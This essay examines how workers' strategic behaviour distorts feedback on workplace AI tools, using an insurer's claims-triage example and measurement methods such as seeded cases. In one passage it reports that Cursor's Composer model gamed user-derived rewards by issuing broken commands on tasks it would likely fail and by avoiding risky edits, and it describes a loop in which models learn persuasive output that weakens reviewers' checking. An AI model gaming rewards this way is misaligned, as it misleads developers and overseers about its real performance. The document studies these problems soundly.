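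When users are strategic, a platform's forecast for a new algorithm can be almost as wrong as possible, even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and they could be rare. With naive users, the platform can make its forecast as accurate as it likes by using a fine enough set of user models. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry therefore recommend algorithms that give users no reason to be strategic, which is part of what they mean by "trustworthy".

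People do seem to behave this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the results for 657. They told some that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second, although the player chose songs at random for everyone. Behaviour also changed when people expected personal recommendations at the end, and nearly half said they tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. This is good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change what people click, but the study did not test how people behave when they have a manager or a job to protect.

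### From one user to a workplace

Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose handlers want the triage tool to stop recommending quick payment for storm-damaged roofs. The tool can't distinguish roofs from other storm damage, so they override it on every storm claim, including claims for broken fences that they would be willing to pay. The next version sends all storm claims to specialists, and fewer bad roof claims get paid.

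Later, the provider builds a version that can tell roofs from fences. It tests the new version on old claims by counting how often its recommendations match the handlers' choices. The new version scores badly because it correctly recommends quick payment for fences, while the handlers rejected quick payment for every fence in the records. The provider might abandon a tool that the handlers would have welcomed.

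The theory leaves out several features of a workplace. It models a single user whose behaviour determines what the platform infers about her. If the insurer has 50 handlers who contribute equally, each supplies 2% of the data and can achieve little unless others join in, which creates a collective action problem. The theory also assumes that the user fully understands the algorithm, but a handler may not know whether the provider retrains on her clicks. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect imperfect knowledge to make the problems worse, but leave that case to future work. Imperfect knowledge could instead make workers less strategic, since they might not bother to influence a system they don't understand.

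A handler who approves a doubtful recommendation to protect her hourly count is trying to influence her manager's opinion of her, not to change the tool, but her click still ends up in the provider's training data. If the manager later drops the hourly target, her behaviour will change even though the tool hasn't, and the provider may not know why.

The finding that strategic behaviour can help the platform is therefore the least safe to apply to work. It depends on the two sides wanting similar things. A handler who expects the tool to replace her may benefit if it stays mediocre, while the provider wants to renew its licence and the manager may care mostly about speed. If the provider pools data from several insurers, a protest at one could affect the tool used at another whose staff have no complaint.

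The warning about reusing old data is more likely to hold because it assumes only that people's responses depend on the system and rules they work under. It doesn't require perfect knowledge or only one user.

### The approval-and-retraining loop

Distorted data could also make people check later outputs less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success and train AI agents to get more of them. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, so the system learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People are then less likely to check carefully, and their next approvals become a worse guide to quality. The loop can arise without developers intending it, as long as what users approve differs from what they would approve after proper scrutiny.

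There is some evidence that repeated approval weakens checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which alone proves little because most commands are safe. Anthropic also had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

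Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that caught 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Part of the decline may also reflect who got that far, because people who click quickly see more requests. Still, the decline is large, and the testers knew they were being evaluated. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they don't approve everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

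*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, by turning programmers' reactions into rewards, and how it can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. These cases show that a model can learn to manipulate feedback from real users, but neither shows a model learning to make bad work look good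 to a tired reviewer.

The last link, from retraining back to weaker checking, is mostly conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that some treat fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. In a trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by between 14 and 18 percentage points, even though they had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its limits. These findings suggest persuasive output could weaken checking, but none of the studies retrained a model on poor approvals and then measured whether people checked its work less carefully.

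| Link in the loop | Evidence | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| People check less as approvals pile up | Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later | Whether the decline continues over months in a real job |
| Developers count user responses as success | Cursor trains its models this way | How many providers of other workplace tools do the same |
| The model learns to exploit those responses | Composer did so in two ways | Whether models learn to exploit tired reviewers |
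| The new output weakens checking further | Separate studies of flattery, fluency and wrong advice | Whether retraining on poor approvals causes this |

Jackson and colleagues see reason for optimism because real users trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is plausible for programmers, who often find out quickly if the code they accepted doesn't work. It is less reassuring for the insurer, because a handler who approves an overpayment may never learn of the mistake.

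## Detecting and correcting the distortion

The insurer can measure how often handlers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. It can then use these two rates to estimate the tool's real error rate from the distorted clicks, and to distinguish a handler who keeps finding mistakes from one who rejects whatever the tool recommends.

### Seeded cases and the corrected error rate

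A seeded case has a known right answer and is placed among real cases to test the checker. The insurer could take closed claims whose correct route nobody disputes, change the names and dates, and attach a right recommendation to some and a wrong one to others. It would put these claims in the handlers' normal queue and measure h, the share of wrong recommendations they override, and f, the share of right recommendations they override.

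Rearranging the formula for the override rate, r = e·h + (1 − e)·f, gives the tool's error rate:

e = (r − f) / (h − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Subtracting f removes the overrides that handlers would make even if the tool were never wrong, and dividing by h − f allows for the errors they miss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when one AI model grades another's answers, since an AI grader also makes both kinds of mistake.

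In the month when a fifth of the handlers protested, the override rate was 14.7%. Seeded cases would show that the staff as a whole overrode 74% of wrong recommendations and 11.6% of right ones, so

e = (14.7% − 11.6%) / (74% − 11.6%) = 5%

which is the tool's true error rate. The correction can also expose blanket approval. In the month when it hid the doubling of the tool's error rate to 10%, seeded cases would give h = 48% and f = 1.2%. With the unchanged override rate of 5.9%, the formula would return 10%.

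Resistance still makes the estimate less precise. If the insurer knows h and f exactly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) over n claims is

√(r(1 − r) / n) / (h − f)

As h approaches f, the denominator shrinks and the standard error grows. The table shows what happens as more handlers override half of all recommendations at random.

| Handlers overriding at random | h | f | Override rate (r) | Standard error at 10,000 claims |
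|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.3 points |
| A fifth | 74% | 11.6% | 14.7% | 0.6 points |
| Half | 65% | 26% | 28.0% | 1.2 points |
| Nine tenths | 53% | 45.2% | 45.6% | 6.4 points |

If everyone did it, h would equal f and the clicks would contain no information about the tool.

In practice, the insurer has to estimate h and f from a limited number of seeded cases. Lee and colleagues give a formula that allows for this. In the insurer's terms, with m₁ seeded cases where the recommendation is wrong and m₀ where it is right, the square of the standard error is

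[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + e² · h(1 − h)/m₁ ] / (h − f)²

With 200 right and 200 wrong seeded recommendations, the standard error in the protest month rises from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, so the insurer could conclude only that the tool's error rate was probably below 12%. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from f, because 95% of real recommendations are right and a small mistake in f affects every one of them. If 350 of the 400 were right, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find the best split.

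An insurer that only wants to know the tool's error rate would do better to have experts determine the right answer for 400 randomly chosen real claims, which would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But only about 20 of those claims would have wrong recommendations, too few to show how well handlers catch them. Seeded cases are better for measuring how well handlers catch errors, and a claim can test many handlers once experts have determined the right answer.

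### When the correction misleads

Old measurements of h and f can be worse than none. If the insurer had measured h at 80% and f at 2% before blanket approval spread, and kept using those figures, the formula would have given an error rate of 5% for the tool when the true rate was 10%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same danger when AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's h − f (Youden's J) was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's figures to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In some of the paper's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. The insurer would take a similar risk if it tested its handlers on the old version of the triage tool and reused the results for a new version whose mistakes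 were harder to spot.

The formula also fails when checkers object to almost nothing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one of several recent papers to use it, had an AI model judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and tested the model on 164 pairs with known answers. The model wrongly matched 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs, so any raw match rate below 3.2% would have produced a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. Such a zero is not evidence that errors are absent. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic checker flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with AI agents, so the correction found no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

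### Telling justified refusal from obstruction

Seeded cases can also show why a particular person overrides recommendations, as long as they include both right and wrong ones. Suppose the insurer gives each of four handlers 20 cases with right recommendations and 20 with wrong ones, drawn from the kinds of claim they normally see.

| Handler | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate on real claims |
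|---|---|---|---|
| Flood specialist, whose claims the tool gets wrong 40% of the time | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 39% |
| Cautious handler with ordinary claims | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Protester who overrides at random | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Protester who overrides everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The flood specialist, the cautious handler and the random protester have almost the same override rate, so a manager who set a limit of, say, 20% would reprimand all of them. The specialist overrides the tool often because it is bad at floods, and her overrides are the best evidence the insurer has of that fault. The cautious handler can tell good advice from bad but rejects a recommendation on slight doubt. Only the protesters' overrides are unrelated to whether the tool was right. If the insurer had seeded only wrong recommendations, the handler who overrides everything would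 have got the top score.

Even a handler who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often may be acting in good faith. She may be tired or badly trained, or the screen may leave out something she needs. To find out, the insurer could give her similar claims without showing her the tool's recommendation. If she routes them correctly, she has the skill, but something about working with the tool keeps her from applying that skill. If she routes them badly, she probably needs training.

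The evidence of sabotage is stronger when a handler overrides 16 of the 20 right recommendations and only 2 of the wrong ones. Someone who was guessing would reject both at about the same rate, so this handler can evidently tell them apart. She might still have an innocent explanation, such as an outdated rule that she applies faithfully, so her manager should ask for her reasons before accusing her.

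The insurer's answers may also be wrong. If several reliable handlers fail the same seeded case, they may have noticed a sign of fraud that the insurer missed when it closed the claim. Other handlers may refuse the tool on principle, for example because it uses customers' medical records. A handler who openly rejects everything for this reason will score no better than a protester, but seeded cases cannot test whether her objection is sound.

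### Gold questions in crowd work

Companies that pay crowd workers to label data have long used seeded cases, which they call gold questions. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) used 45 of every 385 references, about 12%, as gold questions and marked a worker's contributions for rejection if the answers didn't match the known ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites evidence that workers become more accurate when they are rewarded for answering gold questions correctly, but also that they can defeat the questions by colluding.

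Gold questions work less well if they are too easy or too few. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers clearly outperformed poor ones on relatively hard tasks, but that the two groups differed very little on easy ones. The insurer would therefore learn little about its handlers from a claim with an obvious answer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers start to spot gold questions when a small pool forces the employer to repeat them. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides.

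A handler who decides 200 claims a month would get about 14 seeded cases under this rule. That is enough to estimate h and f for the whole staff over time, but too few to judge her fairly on one month's results. If half of the 14 recommendations were wrong, a careful handler who catches 80% of errors would have a 15% chance of missing three or more of the seven. Among 50 equally careful handlers, about seven would look careless in any given month by chance.

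### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports probably run the best-studied system of seeded cases. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. European rules require screeners at many airports who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the threat images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray,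 but only 8% when it was in a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats, because the unrealistic planted threats are easier to find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who score high also tend to do well on a separate certification test. But the scores count only hits, so a screener who flagged every bag would get 100%. Planting threats may also improve detection by making targets less rare, because people miss more targets when they are rare.

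Undercover tests produce much worse results. According to ABC News, American investigators posing as passengers got through security in 67 of 70 attempts, and Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. These tests cover the equipment, procedures and passenger searches as well as the person at the X-ray screen, so unrealistic images may not explain the whole gap.

Better evidence that workers recognise tests comes from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Teams from Transportation Security Administration (TSA) headquarters and from local airport staff ran the same undercover scenarios. GAO analysed more than 15,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. In each six-month period, checkpoint screeners caught fewer threats when headquarters ran the test, by a wider margin than TSA allows. One screener told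 GAO that staff often knew about a local test because the testers used the same bag every time. GAO had earlier reported that an independent contractor's tests also suggested TSA's own results overstated screeners' performance.

When checkers recognise test cases, the results can make the AI tool look worse as well as making the checkers look better. If the insurer's protesters recognised every seeded case and handled it properly, the insurer would measure h as 80% and f as 2%. Applying the formula to the real override rate of 14.7% would then give an error rate of 16.3%, more than three times the true figure.

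Another TSA office took more care to keep its tests secret. It chose airports at random, told the local director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after a single round. It also excluded results from officers who had already been tested with the same item. An insurer could change its seeded claims often and send them to many handlers on the same day. But good tests help only if someone acts on the results. The TSA office had submitted nine weaknesses to the agency's process for fixing them since 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them.

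### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the same case without seeing the original decision. The insurer could ask a senior handler to route a random sample of claims again, with the tool's recommendation hidden too. The review needs no answer key, and because it uses real claims, the first handler has no test cases to recognise. Comparing the decisions shows where the handlers disagree with each other and with the tool.

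Hiding the earlier decision can make a reviewer less likely to agree with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 1,119,191 women in England, where two readers check each scan. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. If the first reader saw nothing wrong, it made no difference whether the second reader knew.

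Whether blinding improves care is less certain. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected, though a slightly larger share of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded (22.1% against 20.6%). A Dutch study they cite found that blinded pairs of readers caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, but the programme it studied did not send disagreements to arbitration.

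A second opinion can also change how readily people raise an alarm without making them much better at telling good cases from bad. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes a British study of breast MRI in which double reading raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% but lowered specificity from 88% to 81%. In the insurer's terms, h rose by 11 percentage points and f by 7, so h − f rose by only 4.

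Second readers make mistakes too. In a French study in the same review, they found missed injuries in 85 of 177 trauma patients but overlooked injuries in 14. Across the review's 46 studies, disagreement rates ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. Many disagreements are minor. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 reports, but only 5.6% of the reports had discrepancies serious enough to change treatment. Since every review takes a specialist's time, Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk examinations. If the insurer did this, it should still review a small random sample of everything else, or it would never learn of problems in claims it had wrongly classed as safe.

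### Random audits and random assignment

Auditors can also compare decisions with what happened later, such as a confirmed fraud or a successful appeal. They need a random sample of all claims, including those where the handler accepted the tool's advice. In the protest month, 130 of the 8,528 recommendations that handlers accepted were wrong, and an audit of overrides alone would find none of them. These errors are rare enough that an auditor who checked 200 accepted recommendations could expect to find only about three. The auditor would also have to investigate some paid claims to find out whether they were fraudulent.

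Auditors who know how a case turned out tend to think the warning signs were obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study of earlier scans from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 41% of the scans, compared with 75% for reviewers who did. The insurer's auditors should therefore judge the file before they learn the outcome, using only what the handler saw.

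Outcomes may also arrive too late to help. Cooper and colleagues had to count cancers that appeared up to three years after a scan to find those that readers had missed. By the time the insurer had three years of outcomes, its provider might have retrained the triage tool many times. Late outcomes are still a good check on whether earlier estimates from seeded cases and blind reviews were roughly right.

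Assigning claims at random allows a fair comparison of handlers. If 50 careful handlers each get 200 random claims, each should override about 12, and usually between 5 and 18. Harder claims alone can't explain a handler with 40 overrides. Random assignment doesn't show whether she is right, though, and she could be the only one who is checking properly. Identifying the skilled minority of bail judges required data on outcomes as well as nearly random assignment.

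Without random assignment, it is easy to give the wrong explanation for a difference. In Cooper and colleagues' study, first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although nobody had yet made a decision that could influence them. So at least part of the difference probably came from the screening centres. Random assignment would be impractical for antique boats, which need a specialist, but the insurer could still randomise claims among qualified handlers.

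### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If several people judge the same cases, their pattern of agreement can reveal who is reliable even when nobody knows the right answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate each person's h and f. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

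Suppose one handler overrides a recommendation that two colleagues accept. She overrides 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, while each colleague overrides 60% of wrong ones and 40% of right ones. On hard claims, where the tool is wrong 30% of the time, the chance that she is right would be 77% under the model, even though she is outvoted.

The method assumes that, for any given right answer, one person's errors are unrelated to another's, so it can fail badly if people make the same mistakes. If most of the handlers agreed to reject every storm claim, the model could rate the tool as always wrong about storms and the few careful handlers as unreliable. Labellers who secretly used the same chatbot could distort its estimates in the same way. Adding some seeded cases would help, because the model could then compare the majority's answers with ones that don't depend on the majority.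 The insurer would also have to send some claims to several handlers, because claims that only one person has seen give the method little information.

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes simpler checks that flag workers with unusual answers, or use traces of their behaviour during a task to predict errors and cheating. Unusual answers justify a closer look, but in the insurer's office they could equally come from the flood specialist.

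### Confidential interviews

Managers can learn things from interviews that no log contains, as Pruss's interviews with Pennsylvania's judges showed. Interviews can also reveal faults in the tests, as when a screener told GAO about the reused bag. Before Riz à Porta and colleagues asked people to rate images, they interviewed nine screeners using a prepared list of technical faults. Four of the screeners raised a problem that wasn't on the list: the threats were in places no terrorist would choose. In the later ratings, 26% of the images had this problem.

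The insurer would need an interviewer who doesn't report to the handlers' managers and can promise handlers that nothing they say will affect their jobs. Even then, the manager of a team of four may work out who made a complaint without seeing a name. Like survey answers, interviews are weak evidence of how common a problem is. They are most useful for deciding what to count and for explaining a pattern the insurer has already found in its seeded cases or audits.

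### Decisions without a right answer

Seeded cases have to come from decisions that someone can settle, and these may be easier than other decisions. Handlers could score well on them and still do badly on claims that experts disagree about. Some decisions, such as the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants, may have no correct answer. A blind review could at least show whether other judges would have been as lenient. Gaube and colleagues describe testing whether human oversight meets legal requirements as an unsolved problem, partly because those requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria.

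Handlers may also see hidden tests as a trap, especially if they can be fired for a poor score. They then have a reason to hunt for the test cases, which makes the results less accurate, and to avoid other kinds of observation, as the airport screeners did with the cameras. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the average h and f for the whole staff, so the insurer could run it without recording which handler made which decision. The insurer then couldn't identify a saboteur or a handler who needs training, but its estimate of the tool's error rate might well be more accurate, because handlers would have less to fear from the test.

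## Giving workers less reason to resist

The insurer can keep making its hidden tests harder to recognise, or it can give handlers less reason to look for them. Employers can do this in several ways, such as by promising not to punish people for what they report or by signing an agreement with a union. There is good evidence that some of these measures make workers more willing to use a system or report problems, but much less evidence that the resulting data is more accurate.

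### Keeping feedback out of performance reviews

The insurer could bar managers from using a handler's overrides, ratings or incident reports to assess, discipline or dismiss her. The handler would then have less to gain from accepting a recommendation she doubts.

Ride-hailing shows what happens without such a rule. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they took rides they thought were dangerous because they feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and could lead to the loss of their accounts. A platform that counted those acceptances as approval would badly misjudge what drivers thought of its offers.

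A promise to workers will probably achieve little if managers can still open the log. The freelancers in Almog's study held back from visible AI use even when they were told that the evaluator knew of their good track record.

The rule also has to cover figures that reveal overrides indirectly. Suppose a claim takes five minutes and an override adds another five. A handler who overrides 6% of recommendations closes about 11.3 claims an hour. The flood specialist, who rightly overrides 39%, closes 8.6, so she looks 24% slower even if her manager never sees her overrides. The insurer would have to allow extra time for each override.

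The main objection is that managers lose evidence about careless or hostile staff. The insurer could let an internal auditor hold the names and release them only on strong evidence of deliberate falsification. Some negligent handlers would then keep their jobs longer, and handlers who distrust the auditor would still be careful about what they record.

### Non-punitive reporting in aviation and medicine

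Aviation has tried this approach for half a century. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting voluntary safety reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing them. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

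In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people in aviation who reported their own mistakes. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) reports that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. That increase is obviously too large to be explained by more dangerous airspace alone. But the law also made reporting compulsory and set fines for failing to report, so the increase can't show how much protection would achieve on its own.

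Fear is only part of the problem. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. In roughly six out of ten events, staff didn't think what happened was something to report. Immunity can't help with that, so the insurer would also have to give its handlers examples of what counts as an AI incident, since a badly routed claim looks much like any other.

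Pilots have a selfish reason to report, because a report can save them from a fine. A handler who overrides a bad recommendation has done nothing wrong, so immunity offers them nothing. But a handler who approved one and noticed too late has something to lose. Protected reporting could therefore be most useful for errors that don't appear in the override log.

One objection to promising immunity is that managers may misread the results. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared hospital units and found that the better-led ones reported more medication errors, probably because nurses there felt able to discuss them. If the insurer's incident reports rise tenfold after it promises immunity, the provider may conclude that its latest update has failed. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a tool fails, though each report can still reveal a real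 fault.

### Letting workers change the output

People may accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They paid 288 participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and offered them a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 points on average. Participants had to decide in advance whether to use it.

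When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could change forecasts also made more accurate predictions on average, because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, 47% of people chose a model they couldn't change, compared with about 70% of those who could adjust it. It made little difference whether they could adjust it by 10 points, 5 or only 2. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose it for later forecasts.

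In *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) replicated the main result. They also found that letting participants influence the algorithm's input instead of its output did much less to make them accept it.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that letting people adjust an algorithm's advice increased its use but reduced accuracy. The 292 participants chose between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from a person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option of adjusting its advice raised that share by seven percentage points. Accuracy fell because participants were less likely to intervene when the advice was at its worst.

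Limiting how much an overseer can adjust an AI's output also hides the size of its large errors. Suppose the insurer adds a tool that estimates repair costs and lets handlers change each estimate by up to 10%. The tool estimates €4,000 for a roof that will cost €9,000, and the handler raises the figure as far as she can, to €4,400. The record shows a correction of €400 when the tool was wrong by €5,000. If the provider trains on these corrections, its data will show many small mistakes and no large ones. The insurer could keep the limit on payments but let handlers separately record the figure they think is right.

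These experiments measured whether people would use a forecast when they were paid for accuracy. None of the participants stood to lose a job to the model. The chance to make a small adjustment may satisfy someone who wants some control over the result, but it offers little to a handler who expects the tool to replace her.

### Involving workers in design

Employees who help to design a system can point out missing information before the gap reaches the log. They may also understand what their feedback is for. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with small groups of experts in psychology and computer science. Each group checked an AI system's marking of student tests, then discussed what would have helped and built a paper model of a better interface.

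The overseers had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with research on job design into twelve considerations for designing oversight tools.

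The work people enjoy may not produce the best data, though. Participants liked concentrating on the tests that were easy and pleasant to mark. If the insurer's handlers did the same, the quality team would again get its feedback from easy cases. Participants also liked learning where the AI was weak and checking borderline answers, both of which should catch more errors. The workshops used paper interfaces, so they couldn't test whether the designs would improve anyone's checking.

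*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) examined how helping to plan a change affected workers at a Virginia pyjama factory that often altered their tasks. One group only received an explanation of the new job and its piece rate. Its output fell and stayed low, members complained about the rate, and 17% quit within 40 days. Two groups in which everyone helped plan the change recovered quickly and ended up about 14% above their earlier output, and nobody quit.

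The groups had only 7 to 18 members and did different work. But when the factory later moved the remaining members of the first group to another job with full participation, output recovered quickly this time. *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (French, Israel and Ås, 1960) describes a similar trial in a shoe factory, which found no effect on output. Participation can evidently reduce resistance, but not reliably. Neither study involved workers checking a machine's decisions.

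Gartner advises companies to pilot AI with employees who are "digitally curious" and collaborate easily, and to use their feedback when deciding whether to expand it. Their ratings may be a poor guide to how the tool will perform for everyone else, so the insurer should invite some sceptics to its pilot, including the flood specialist. Gartner also suggests using usage data to help sort employees by their attitudes to AI. Workers who learn of this will have a new reason to manage what the log records about them.

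### Bargaining over deployment

A worker who objects to an AI system on her own takes a personal risk. A union or works council (a body that employees elect to represent them within a company) can make the same objection openly, before the system is in use. It can also get promises about jobs and monitoring that she could not get alone.

South Korea's metalworkers' union signed an unusually strong agreement with the industry's employers' association on 27 November 2026. Lee reports that companies must notify the union before introducing AI into members' work processes or personnel management. If the union asks, both sides must review the effects on jobs and working conditions. The company may introduce the AI only after they agree on measures for employment, training, safety and privacy. In July, Hyundai Motor and its union were close to a special agreement on consultation over AI, according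 to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026).

Most Korean employers have no duty to go this far. Under guidance that the labour ministry issued in September, a company need not bargain over the decision to adopt AI, according to a lawyer's commentary (김, 2026). It must bargain over the consequences once changes to working conditions are objectively foreseeable, for example when it has announced transfers or is drawing up redundancy plans. The possibility of job losses alone does not create this duty.

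This may reward employers for staying vague, because a company with no definite staffing plan can postpone bargaining. But vagueness also has a drawback, since Lee also reports Gartner's finding that AI use rises by up to 24% when employees understand their future role and feel confident about the value of their work. The figure measures only use, and more use may not mean better feedback. In the Korean survey of games workers, only 26.7% said management and labour were formally discussing AI.

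In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes many tools that log what each person does. But in January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT. Employees were using it through private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did. An employer can therefore avoid bargaining by not keeping a log, but it then has no record of how the AI performs.

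The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for the apps that manage couriers, drivers and other platform workers. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also ask for a review of a decision. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

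These rules could make the data more accurate as well as fairer. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Without a review, the platform would have kept them on record as offenders.

The directive also gives special protection from adverse treatment to the qualified staff who monitor a platform's automated systems, according to Equinet (2024), a network of European equality bodies. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support, but contains no similar protection against dismissal.

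Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Late governments risk fines. Until they act, workers in those countries generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The directive also wouldn't cover the insurer's handlers, who don't work through a platform.

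Employers can fairly object that bargaining is slow, and that a union may use safety concerns to protect jobs from a tool that works well. Bargaining may also fail to address oversight. The Korean agreement covers jobs, training, safety and privacy, but a company could honour all of those terms and still rank its workers by how often they override the AI. It is too early to tell whether the agreement will change how workers use AI or what they report about it.

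### What a trustworthy algorithm would require

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's theory makes it possible to state what all these promises would have to achieve. Cen and colleagues call an algorithm κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

U(strategic) ≤ U(naive)

U(naive) ≥ κ

U is the user's worst-case long-run payoff. The first condition means that a user who responds naturally does at least as well as one who plans her responses to influence the system. The second guarantees that a user who responds naturally gets a payoff of at least κ.

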